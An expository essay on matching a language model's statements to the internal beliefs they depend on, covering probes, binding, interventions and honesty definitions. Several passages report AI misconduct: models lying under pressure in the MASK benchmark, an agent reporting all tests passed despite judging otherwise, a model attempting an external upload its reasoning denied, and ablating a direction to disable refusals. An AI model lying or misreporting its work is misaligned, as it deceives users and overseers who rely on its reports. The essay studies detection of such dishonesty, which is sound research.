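# Matching a language model's statements to the internal beliefs they depend on

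## How a language model produces a sentence, and what can be read inside it

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until it predicts well what comes next, and it answers questions by continuing the conversation in the same way. During training it acquires a great deal of information about the world, and researchers who study the numbers inside such networks often speak of a model's beliefs. A belief in this sense is an internal state that represents something as true and that the model uses as such. The word implies nothing about consciousness. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) likewise uses less loaded terms, such as "models" and "goals", without implying consciousness, and says that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees.

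Suppose a model writes, "You will need euros to visit the Eiffel Tower." An obvious guess is that this statement rests on three beliefs inside the model: the tower is in Paris, Paris is in France, and France uses the euro. No method yet reliably confirms or refutes such a guess for open-ended text. The partial methods that exist all work on the same machinery.

### From tokens to a sentence

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the model runs again. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the probabilities at each step, P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) and so on.

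Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens within one run of a transformer, the design behind these models. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position, a running record that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position on its own. If x is the residual stream at one position, a layer does this:

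x ← x + Attention(x and the earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Both parts add to the stream, so its final state is the starting vector plus everything the layers added. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts that state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Attention can't retrieve information from words the model hasn't written yet, and in the euro sentence the model chooses "euros" before it writes "Eiffel Tower". If the user's question named the tower, attention can retrieve the information from there. Otherwise the model must have represented the tower before naming it, and this sort of planning does occur. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, as it wrote rhyming couplets. In about half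 of the poems, they found candidate rhyme words represented at the line break, before the model had begun the line that would end in one of them. So a claim may become complete in the text well after the relevant belief has influenced the wording.

### Weights, activations and directions

A model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same whatever text the model processes. The model computes new activations for each text, at each layer and token position, and these include the states of the residual stream. Both weights and activations can hold beliefs. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Chalmers places a model's equivalent of such a belief in the weights, and its equivalent of a judgement someone is actively making in the activations. We call the first a stored belief and the second an active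 belief.

There is some evidence about where language models store beliefs. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-2 XL with phrases such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored internal states one at a time. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, and most of that effect ran through the MLPs. They also rewrote individual facts by altering the weights of one such MLP.

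Activations are hard to read because single numbers in them seldom mean anything on their own. Many researchers think that models encode properties as directions in the space of possible activations. In a classic example from older word vectors, subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the result to "France" gives a vector close to "Paris". The difference acts as a "capital of" direction. The dot product of an activation and a direction measures how strongly the activation expresses that direction. A direction that an interpretability method treats as one unit of meaning is called a feature. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions overlap and a reading of one can pick up some of another.

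### Changing the activations

Reading the activations shows what they contain. To find out what some part of them does, a researcher changes that part in the middle of a run and lets the rest of the computation continue. Three such interventions recur in the literature.

To ablate part of a model's computation, a researcher can set a component's output to zero, replace it with its average over other texts, or remove only the part of an activation h that lies along one direction u (of length one): h ← h − (h·u)u. Ferrando and colleagues cite a case in which removing a single direction stopped safety-trained models from refusing harmful requests.

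Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher can run the model on a text about Rome and on a matching text about Paris, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the predicted country changes.

Steering adds a direction v to an activation h at a chosen strength α (h ← h + αv). *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) separates its effect on the logits into two parts: the added vector's direct contribution through the residual stream, and the changes it causes in what later layers compute. Because of the direct contribution, steering towards "euro" could make the word "euros" more likely without changing anything the model represents about France.

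Interventions can mislead in other ways. Replacing activations with zeros or noise may push the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text. Later components also sometimes compensate for one that a researcher has removed, which makes the removed component seem unimportant even though it normally matters.

### Three steps from statement to belief

Matching the euro sentence to the beliefs it depends on takes three steps. The first is to find the claim in the text, which is a statement that can be true or false, and fill in its references (who "you" are, and what the money is for). The second is to find candidate beliefs in the model. These are states that represent relevant propositions, where a proposition is the content of a claim or belief about the world. The third is to show which candidate the claim depends on, meaning that changing only that belief would change the claim.

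Even if the model believes all three candidate facts and the claim follows from them, the claim may well rest on a direct association instead. Travel writing often mentions the Eiffel Tower alongside prices in euros, so a model could learn to link the two without using any belief about France.

A language model doesn't always use the beliefs it has when it answers a question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested models on questions that combine two to four facts. Among the questions for which Llama 3-8B knew every component fact when asked about it separately, it answered 1,214 correctly and 1,294 incorrectly. For the older GPT-J-6B, the figures were 408 and 842. These models are small by present standards, and stronger ones may do better.

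Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced the same failure under controlled conditions in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts and some two-fact chains. It learned each individual fact, but its accuracy stayed near chance on chains whose second fact had never served as a second step in training. The lower layers worked out the entity in the middle of the chain. But for these facts, the upper layers had learned only to pass a finished answer to the output, so they could not reason from the middle entity to the answer. A researcher could therefore read a correct, active intermediate result inside the model even though it did not help produce a correct answer.

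A model can also reach the right answer without the chain. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes models that link the first entity directly to the last, and reports that performance falls by nearly a factor of three without these shortcuts. A model can also use both routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They found both a path through a representation of Texas and a shortcut that bypasses it. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so its answer depended on the middle step despite the shortcut. The same test for the euro sentence would replace France with Japan inside the model and check whether the answer changes from euros to yen.

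*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) provides perhaps the clearest demonstration that a state can be present without driving the output. The experimenters gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish with different tasks, and could read the concept "Spanish" from the activations at about the same rate in each. They then replaced that concept with "French" in the activations. The model now said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence planted in the text. The same pattern held across eight passages.

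The swap left some tasks unchanged, which shows only that the model was not using the representation the experimenters had found for those tasks. A model that keeps writing Spanish is clearly still using information about the language in some form. Ferrando and colleagues make the general point about probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from activations. High accuracy shows that the property and the activations are correlated, but not whether the model uses the information.

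### What the match is good for

The model might write "pounds" instead of "euros" because it represents France as using the pound. That is an error, and better information should correct it. The model could also produce the same output while representing France's currency correctly. This looks more like a lie, and more information about European currencies won't fix it.

Another possibility is that the model has the currencies right but believes the tower is in London. Retraining it on the fact that France uses the euro would then not correct the statement, so anyone who wants to correct it has to know which belief is wrong.

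A true statement can also come from a false belief. The editing method of Meng and colleagues can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the method's limitations, quotes an edited model that puts the tower "right across from St Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". Such a model might well produce the euro sentence word for word, because Italy uses the euro too. A fact-checker would pass that sentence, but the model would give a wrong answer if then asked which train to take to the tower.

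An influential definition of honesty for AI systems turns on the same relation. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separated three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true.

On the subject of currency, the model with the tower in Rome could be both honest and truthful. It is deluded about the tower.

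Checking truthfulness means comparing S with the world, while checking honesty means comparing S with the system's belief. For honesty, the checker must first identify a claim in the text and a state in the model and establish that they have the same content, and only then ask whether the system holds that content true. Often there may be no stored belief that corresponds to S. A model could store no belief about what visitors to the Eiffel Tower need, and still hold the three beliefs from which the answer follows. Whether it believes S then seems to depend on whether those beliefs produce the statement, so the honesty check has to cover dependence too. Evans and colleagues similarly expected a good procedure to ascribe beliefs that predict what the system does when it acts competently, and that correspond naturally to the computations causing its behaviour, a condition that a state does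 not meet merely by being readable.

Even once we can match a model's statements to its beliefs, this definition of honesty is fairly weak. It counts a model as honest if the model writes S because the user would like to hear it and also happens to believe S.

Evans and colleagues doubted in 2021 that anyone could enforce honesty across all AI systems. A developer who wanted a system free to lie could make it hard to interpret, and training might make a system harder to interpret without anyone intending it. They recommended standards of truthfulness instead, which require no access to beliefs, but allowed that transparency tools might one day be good enough to make honesty enforceable. Even with perfect tools, one of their worries would remain. If training rewards both honesty and a particular falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Its statement would then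 match its belief, and the error could be found only by comparing the belief with the world.

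## What is matched: the claim in the text and the proposition in the model

### Dividing the text into claims

Suppose the model says, "You will need euros to visit the Eiffel Tower. It's in Paris and usually opens at nine, and some people say the queues are shorter in the evening." Finding the beliefs behind this answer first requires deciding how many claims it makes and what they are.

The pronouns come first. "It" is the Eiffel Tower, and "you" is the person who asked, or perhaps any visitor. The second sentence then splits at each "and", which gives four claims in all:

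- Visitors to the Eiffel Tower need euros.
- The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
- The Eiffel Tower usually opens at nine.
- Some people say that the queues at the Eiffel Tower are shorter in the evening.

The third claim has to keep the word "usually", because without it a single late opening would make the claim false. The fourth claim is about what people say, not how long the queues are, so the model could write it while believing that the queues are longer in the evening.

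Splitting a sentence into separate claims doesn't always work. "The tower is closed today or the website is out of date" asserts neither of its halves, and "if the lift is broken, you can take the stairs" doesn't assert that the lift is broken. A careless split produces a claim the model never made, and any belief a researcher then finds for it is a false match.

The opening sentence, "You will need euros", could mean that the tower charges in euros or that visitors should carry euros in cash. The first reading depends on what currency France uses. The second also depends on whether the ticket office takes cards, and it is false if the office does. The words alone don't settle which claim the model made, but the user's question might, since the sentence makes a different claim in reply to "Can I pay by card?" than in reply to a question about which currency to bring.

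The sentence also implies that the tower is open to visitors and that entry isn't free. There is no obvious place to stop listing such implications. Leaving them all out makes the task manageable, but means missing any model that misleads by implication.

### Two answers about one proposition

Comparing a claim with a belief is much easier if the proposition is fixed in advance. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) does this to measure how often models lie. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition with one open slot, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%". The researchers give the model a prompt that pressures it to fill the slot falsely, then ask about the same proposition in neutral terms. A second language model reads every answer and records which value the answer gives to the slot. An ordinary program then compares the value stated under pressure,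 S, with the value given neutrally, B. The researchers didn't let the second model judge directly whether two answers agreed, because its verdicts were unreliable and hard to interpret.

In the euro case, the proposition might be "Visitors pay for Eiffel Tower tickets in {currency}". Suppose a travel firm asks the model for a brochure promising British tourists that they can pay in their own currency. If the model writes "pounds" in the brochure but answers "euros" to a neutral question, its statement S differs from its belief B, and the benchmark counts the statement as a lie.

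Some answers give no value for the proposition. In MASK, "some people say" gives no value, while "all scientific evidence indicates" does. MASK asks the neutral question three times and adds two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers conflict, or show that the model doesn't know, it records that the model has no belief. It records evasion under pressure separately, and counts neither evasion nor a lack of belief as lying. Among the ten models in its main ranking, all from early 2025 or before, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

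When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the final verdicts matched the automatic ones in only 86.4% of cases, even though the proposition was known beforehand and there was a single slot to fill. Open-ended text should be harder, because someone also has to find the propositions.

MASK treats a belief as a pattern of consistent answers and does not examine the model's internals. It compares two values of the same proposition. This can show that the model contradicted itself about the currency, but not whether "euros" depended on a belief about France.

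Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, give the comparison a more exact form. They propose that software engineers test for "honesty bugs", and define one as follows:

HB(x, y, j) = 1 if F(x) = 1 and, for some proposition p, S(jₚ, p) ≠ S(y, p); otherwise HB(x, y, j) = 0.

Here x is the task with its context and y is the output. F(x) is 1 when the situation calls for faithful communication, which a game that permits bluffing does not. jₚ is the model's judgement about p when it makes its final claim about p. The function S, which here stands for stance, is 1 if the judgement or output affirms p and 0 if it denies p. The definition counts only propositions that the judgement and the output each definitely affirm or deny, so it excludes implied claims, omissions and differences in confidence.

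Xiao and colleagues give the example of an agent that must run software tests and report whether all of them passed. The execution log shows a failure. Just before reporting, the model writes in its reasoning that the tests did not all pass, and then it reports that they did. For the proposition "all tests passed", the judgement has stance 0 and the output has stance 1, so this is an honesty bug. If only the reasoning is removed, the report is still false, but nothing shows what the model judged when it wrote it. Xiao and colleagues call this result inconclusive, whereas a cruder test would classify it as either a lie or an honest mistake.

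A method for matching claims to beliefs needs this third verdict at least as much. If it ranks candidate states by how well they fit a claim, one of them will always rank first, even when none is related to the claim.

Xiao and colleagues prefer to take evidence of the judgement from the model's original reasoning text, which they assume reflects it. They cite a case reported by the AI company Cohere that casts doubt on this assumption. During a cybersecurity task, a model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted an external upload although its reasoning described responding without any tools. The alternative is to ask the model follow-up questions, but it may have changed its judgement by the time it answers. MASK's neutral questions have a related weakness, since they show what the model answers in another setting. Evidence from inside the model, taken as it writes the claim, would avoid the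 problem if anyone could read it reliably.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Nobody has specified the proposition inside the model in advance. Chalmers distinguishes three things that a researcher might hope to find there. A concept, such as France or the euro, is neither true nor false. A proposition, such as "France uses the euro", combines concepts into something that is true or false. An attitude, such as belief, is a stance that the system takes towards a proposition.

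Knowing which concepts are active in a model isn't enough to identify the proposition it represents. Chalmers points out that a system with the concepts "kill" and "humans" active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A model with the concepts "France" and "the euro" active might be representing that France uses the euro, that it doesn't, or that France was slow to print euro notes.

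Finding the proposition also doesn't show what attitude the model has toward it, such as whether the model believes it. Believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal. If a user writes "Suppose France used the pound", the model probably has to represent that proposition to reason about it, without believing it. If the user writes "My brother thinks France uses the pound", the model may represent the same proposition as the brother's belief, in which case its own belief is about the brother. A method that finds "France uses the pound" in the activations and reports it as the model's belief would be wrong in both cases.

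A system's stored beliefs may be impossible to list in full, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests listing only the active attitudes, or searching for those that meet some criterion. On some questions, the model may have no stable stored belief because its verdict changes with the wording. He suggests treating these like the cases of "in-between believing" that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes in people. The model may still make a definite judgement on each occasion, and a particular claim could rest on that judgement.

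Philosophers also ask what makes a state represent one proposition and not another, and Chalmers describes two kinds of answer. In the first view, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as certain neurons represent edges because they fire when edges are present. In the second, a state represents whatever it leads the system to deal with, so if amplifying a state makes a model talk about cats, the state plausibly represents cats. The first view works well for perception but less well for abstract matters such as democracy, and the second often leaves several interpretations open, so theories increasingly use both. Interpretability researchers also use both kinds of evidence, relying on correlation when they train probes and on effects when they intervene.

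Chalmers's central proposal is "thought logging", a system that would take the full computational description of a model and list its attitudes as they change. His sample log is for a chess player. It has the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. For the euro sentence, a log might contain these entries:

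1. Judgement: the user wants to visit the Eiffel Tower.
2. Judgement: the Eiffel Tower is in France.
3. Judgement: France uses the euro.
4. Judgement: the user will need euros.
5. Action: write "You will need euros to visit the Eiffel Tower."

"Reason logging" would add a link from one attitude to another wherever the first played a substantial part in forming the second. With links from entries 1, 2 and 3 to entry 4, a reader could trace the sentence back to the three beliefs. Without those links, a reader couldn't tell whether the model wrote "euros" because of those beliefs or held them but wrote it out of habit.

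Chalmers's account of thought logging comes closest, in the literature covered here, to stating the problem of matching claims to beliefs. Matching requires only the log entries linked to one claim, but it also requires the links themselves, which are the harder part. In January 2025, Chalmers knew of no broad and reliable technique for thought logging, and he expected the work to take decades.

### When a state counts as a belief

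Suppose a researcher trains a probe to distinguish a model's activations on true sentences from its activations on false ones, and the probe classifies "France uses the euro" as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for judging whether the researcher has found a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

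The first is accuracy. The representation should mostly be correct on settled questions that the model ought to know about, since part of the reason for ascribing beliefs is that true ones help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy is a weak test by itself because many other properties correlate with truth on any usable set of sentences, such as being easy to verify online, or being both true and believed by most Westerners.

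In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which were highly accurate on data without negated sentences. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes were not detecting truth in general.

The same result is also relevant to the second criterion, coherence. If the method labels "France uses the euro" true, it should label "France does not use the euro" false and "the euro is France's currency" true. It should also work on combinations such as "France uses the euro and Japan uses the yen". A researcher can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model shouldn't reject both.

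The third criterion, uniformity, requires the same way of reading truth to work across subjects. A probe trained on statements about currencies should also work on statements about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's finding that the direction separating true from false can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. They also admit that the criterion is partly for the researcher's benefit: a model could track truth differently for each subject, but then researchers wouldn't know where to look for the next belief.

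The last criterion is use, meaning that the model must rely on the representation as a belief when it produces its output. To test this, a researcher could push the activation for "France uses the euro" towards false and ask the model what money to pack for a trip to France. Worse advice would be evidence of use. However, behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs. True beliefs about currency are useful to a model whether its goal is to help or to deceive, but the goal changes what it says, so the researcher needs some idea of what that goal is.

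By these standards, the probe's reading is at best a candidate for the model's belief. The probe's accuracy on simple affirmative sentences is weak evidence until the probe also passes tests with negations, other subjects and interventions.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would test whether the model holds a given sentence true, but the researcher would have to supply that sentence. A researcher who starts from "You will need euros" can only guess which sentences to supply.

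### Binding concepts into a proposition

To avoid guessing, a method would have to read a proposition's content from the activations. This requires more than a list of active concepts. If a text puts Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, a model must represent not only the two people and two countries but also who is in which country. This information is called binding. Since the pairing appears only in the text, the model must hold it in its activations, not its weights.

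Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this by adding a kind of tag. The activation at a name is roughly the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for the tag, and likewise for the country:

activation at the k-th name ≈ f(name) + b(k)

activation at the k-th country ≈ g(country) + c(k)

Alice and France share tag 0, while Bob and Thailand share tag 1. When someone asks about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

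If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. The experimenters estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to one activation and subtracted it from the other. In LLaMA 30B, swapping the tags on either the countries or the names reduced accuracy on questions about the first person from 0.99 to 0.00. When they swapped both, the pairs matched again and accuracy rose to 0.97. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

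In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used binding in a three-part method to read whole propositions out of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

The first is a set of concept probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has a direction for every value in its domain. At each token, the probe returns the value whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or nothing if no dot product passes a threshold.

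The second part measures binding. The experimenters moved the tags of two people to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they shifted a name's activation in a direction x and a country's in a direction y, and measured the average probability of the right answer, F(x, y). F is 0.5 without these shifts and rises only if x and y match as tags, so the matrix of its second derivatives, H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF, shows which directions carry binding. They kept the 50 strongest directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The similarity of two activations within this subspace indicates how strongly the model has bound them.

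The third part is a simple lookup. For each country, occupation or food that the probes detect, it takes the name with the highest binding similarity and outputs a proposition such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

Each test passage described two people with three attributes each, making six propositions to recover. Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on passages built from templates, then tested them on short stories with the same content and on Spanish translations. For comparison, they asked the model about each attribute directly. The table gives the share of passages with all six propositions right, then the average overlap between the recovered and correct sets (the number of propositions in both, divided by the number in either).

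| Passages | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.40 / 0.78 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
| Templates, with the instruction "Always answer the opposite." | 0.07 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Short stories, same instruction | 0.04 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Spanish translations, same instruction | 0.06 / 0.51 | 0.24 / 0.76 |
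| Spanish translations, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.68 |

Binding did a good deal of the work. With a random subspace in its place, the overlap on templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33.

The lower rows are the most relevant to honesty. The model answered wrongly while the probes still recovered most of the information in the passage, so at least some of the right information was present when it answered. But it is hard to call a wrong answer a lie when the model was prompted to give it. In the last row, where the wrong answers come from training, the probes got all six propositions right in only 9% of passages. In a further test of stereotypes about gender and occupation, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, which suggests that the stereotypes affect how the model binds a person to a gender as well as how it answers.

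The method depends on a small closed world. Each domain has between 14 and 60 values, and the domain determines the relation, so any country bound to a person becomes the place where that person lives. If a passage said that someone was born in Italy and lives in Japan, the method would presumably report that the person lives in both countries, and it might well turn "Carol has never lived in Italy" into LivesIn(Carol, Italy). The probes also don't detect the attitude a passage takes toward a proposition, so a passage that begins "Suppose that" could give the same propositions as one that asserts them.

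The binding similarity also can't identify roles, because it is symmetric. For "A deceives B", it could show at most that A and B go together, not which one deceives the other. Feng and colleagues leave the binding of roles to later work. Even with three people in a passage, their similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

A later paper, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), reports that models retrieve bound items in three ways, based on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and ten binding tasks. Retrieval by position in the order works well for entities near the beginning or end of the context but is unreliable in the middle. The models supplement it with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the entity it goes with, and a reflexive mechanism, which points to the item directly. A probe built around a single kind of tag could therefore miss bindings that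 the model makes in another way.

All the propositions in these experiments come from a passage in the model's context. The important propositions for the euro sentence come from the model's weights, and nobody has shown that the model assembles "France uses the euro" from tagged parts when it recalls the fact.

### Is there a proposition to find?

The methods so far assume that some state in the activations has the content of a proposition. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) found early evidence for this by testing the language models BART and T5 on simple stories in which things change, such as liquids moving between beakers. Linear probes could read the current properties of each object, and altering the representations had predictable effects on the text the models then generated. But *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022)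 concluded from models' predictions in such settings that the models were either not capturing the state of the world or not using it.

The most detailed study of the question, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026), gave models descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The text ended with "Box 1 contains the", which the model had to continue. If the model kept a running picture of all seven boxes, as a person might, a probe on the last token should be able to recover each object's location.

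In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of an object mentioned in the text were right less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. Probes that tested only whether an object was in the box named in the question were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. The experimenters also looked for the updated contents at the instructions themselves and didn't find them. They concluded that the model gathers the relevant information from the whole text once the question names a box. Before that, the model has the information needed to derive "the watch is in Box 1", but apparently no state with that content.

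When Tang and colleagues erased a signal at the word "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model's answers about the removed object changed. That signal seems to mark the object as removed from every box, not only the one the instruction named. A probe at the box number could also read that this particular object had left this particular box. That information looks like a properly bound proposition, but erasing it didn't change the model's answers.

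If so, the model should make certain mistakes. Suppose the hat is in Box 3 and the text contains the pointless instruction "Remove the hat from Box 0". A model that marks the hat as removed everywhere will leave it out of Box 3. CodeLlama-13B did this in 84% of such cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When the experimenters erased the mark at the object, the hat reappeared in Box 3 in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's.

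Anyone matching the claim "Box 3 is empty" to a belief would have been badly misled here. The readable state, that the hat is not in Box 0, is accurate and unrelated to the mistake. The claim instead depends on a state closer to "no hat", which is hardly a proposition.

These models are small by present standards, and they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Linear probes can also miss information that a model stores in a more complex form. Still, the result shows that good answers don't require a running list of propositions, and it suggests looking for an active belief close to the point where the model uses it.

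Saying that a model believes something describes it as an agent, whereas its weights and activations belong to a description of an algorithm, and the parts of these two descriptions may not correspond one to one. Sometimes they do, as with the single direction that controls refusal. But a belief could also consist of several simpler states, or the model could hold the same fact in different forms and use different ones depending on how a question is worded. The model could even have no separate part that corresponds to the belief. For example, we might naturally say that a chess program that searches through possible continuations knows one move is better than another, even though nothing inside it may represent that fact before the search has run.

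We don't seem to need a general theory to make progress on simple facts like "Paris is in France", since researchers have found and changed states for quite a few of them. It's much less clear that this extends to "this safeguard is adequate" or "there are no security flaws in this program", the sort of claims people most want to check. Such judgements may depend on a great deal of computation, with no single state that holds the verdict before the end.

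But capable models behave very much as if they had definite beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used three kinds of uncertain question: whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They took 500 cases of each kind and asked a model for 16 different responses to each case, some of them probabilities and others decisions, including bets at stated odds.

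They then tried to explain all 16 with one number z between 0 and 1, standing for how strongly the model believes the proposition in question. For each yes-or-no decision j, they assumed

logit Pr(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)). A stronger belief thus always makes the same choice more likely, and each decision has its own threshold. To test the idea, they estimated z from some of a model's responses and predicted the rest.

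For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably help. The predictions also carried over to subjects and ways of framing the decision that weren't used to fit the formula. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions shifted when the same choice was presented as a bet. In the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of z.

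This is good evidence that "the model believes this patient is probably ill" is a useful description, but it doesn't show that the model contains a state corresponding to z. A model that works out the answer afresh each time, by the same reliable method, would be just as consistent as one that looks it up. So the September result is compatible with what Tang and colleagues found inside their models. This makes matching harder, because an intervention needs something to change, and consistent answers don't guarantee that there is one place to change it.

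Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single run of it. They had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 each write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. Differences between the passages accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a given case. A fresh conversation can therefore give a rough idea of what a model believes, but the model's reasoning in the run that produced the claim may have led it to a different belief.

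## What it means for a claim to depend on a belief

Suppose a model writes "You will need euros", and a researcher has found the belief "France uses the euro" active inside it. The claim depends on the belief if changing the belief, with everything else held fixed, would change the claim. This is a counterfactual, because it concerns what the model would have written if it had believed something else. We can usually only guess at counterfactuals like this about people, but a researcher can test them in a language model by changing its activations and running the computation again.

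### The definition as an intervention

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow a notation from causal inference in which do(Z = z′) means setting a quantity Z inside the model to z′, whatever the model would have computed for it. In this notation, the dependence of a claim C on a belief B, given a prompt x, is

D = P(C | x) − P(C | x, do(B = b′)),

where b′ is a state that represents something else, such as "France uses the pound". If the claim has a probability of 0.98 normally and 0.10 after the change, D is 0.88. A negative D means that the belief makes the claim less likely.

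The formula uses the claim's probability because the model samples its words, so a second run could produce a different sentence even if nothing inside the model had changed. Strictly, C covers every wording that makes the same claim, but there are too many to add up their probabilities. Experiments usually compare two words instead, such as "euros" and "pounds". The margin is the logit of "euros" minus the logit of "pounds", and "euros" is more probable when the margin is positive.

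Holding the rest fixed means fixing the prompt, the weights and any beliefs that the model doesn't compute from B, and letting everything else change with B. The belief about France's currency probably affects the wording through some later state, such as "the user will need euros". If the researcher froze that state at its original value, changing the belief would have no effect, and the claim would wrongly seem independent of it. McGrath and colleagues call the effect that remains when everything else is frozen the direct effect. Dependence has to be what they call the total effect, which is the effect of letting a change spread through the later computation.

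This can leave the model with beliefs that contradict each other. If the model also represents France as a eurozone member, it might work out the currency again from that, and the test would show no dependence.

The choice of b′ also matters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected twelve neurons (single coordinates inside the MLPs) that seemed important. Setting them to zero cut the margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals hardly changed the margin, because the neurons had almost the same values on every question. The answer depended on these neurons, but apparently not on anything they represented about Paris. A test of dependence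 on a belief should therefore replace the belief with a different proposition, preferably using values that the model itself produces on another text.

### Expressing a belief, resting on it and sharing its topic

"You will need euros" can be related to a belief in at least three ways:

- It expresses the belief that the user will need euros, which has the same content.
- It rests on the belief that France uses the euro, which is a premise for it.
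- It shares a topic with the belief that the euro replaced the franc.

The dependence test should rule out the belief about the franc, because a model that came to believe the euro had replaced some other currency in France would still tell visitors to bring euros. A method that ranks beliefs by their similarity to the claim might rank the belief about the franc highly and "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" near the bottom, even though the model would change its claim if it came to believe the tower was in London.

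Changing a belief can change a claim whether the claim expresses that belief or relies on it as a premise, so the test doesn't distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires comparing the content of the claim with that of the belief. A claim can also have the same content as a belief without depending on it, as when a model tells users what they would like to hear and happens to believe it too.

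### When a cause is a reason

In philosophy, the basing relation is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* surveys attempts to define it. The relation matters because a person can have an excellent reason for a belief and still hold the belief for a bad reason. Similarly, a model can believe the three facts behind the euro claim but make the claim by direct association.

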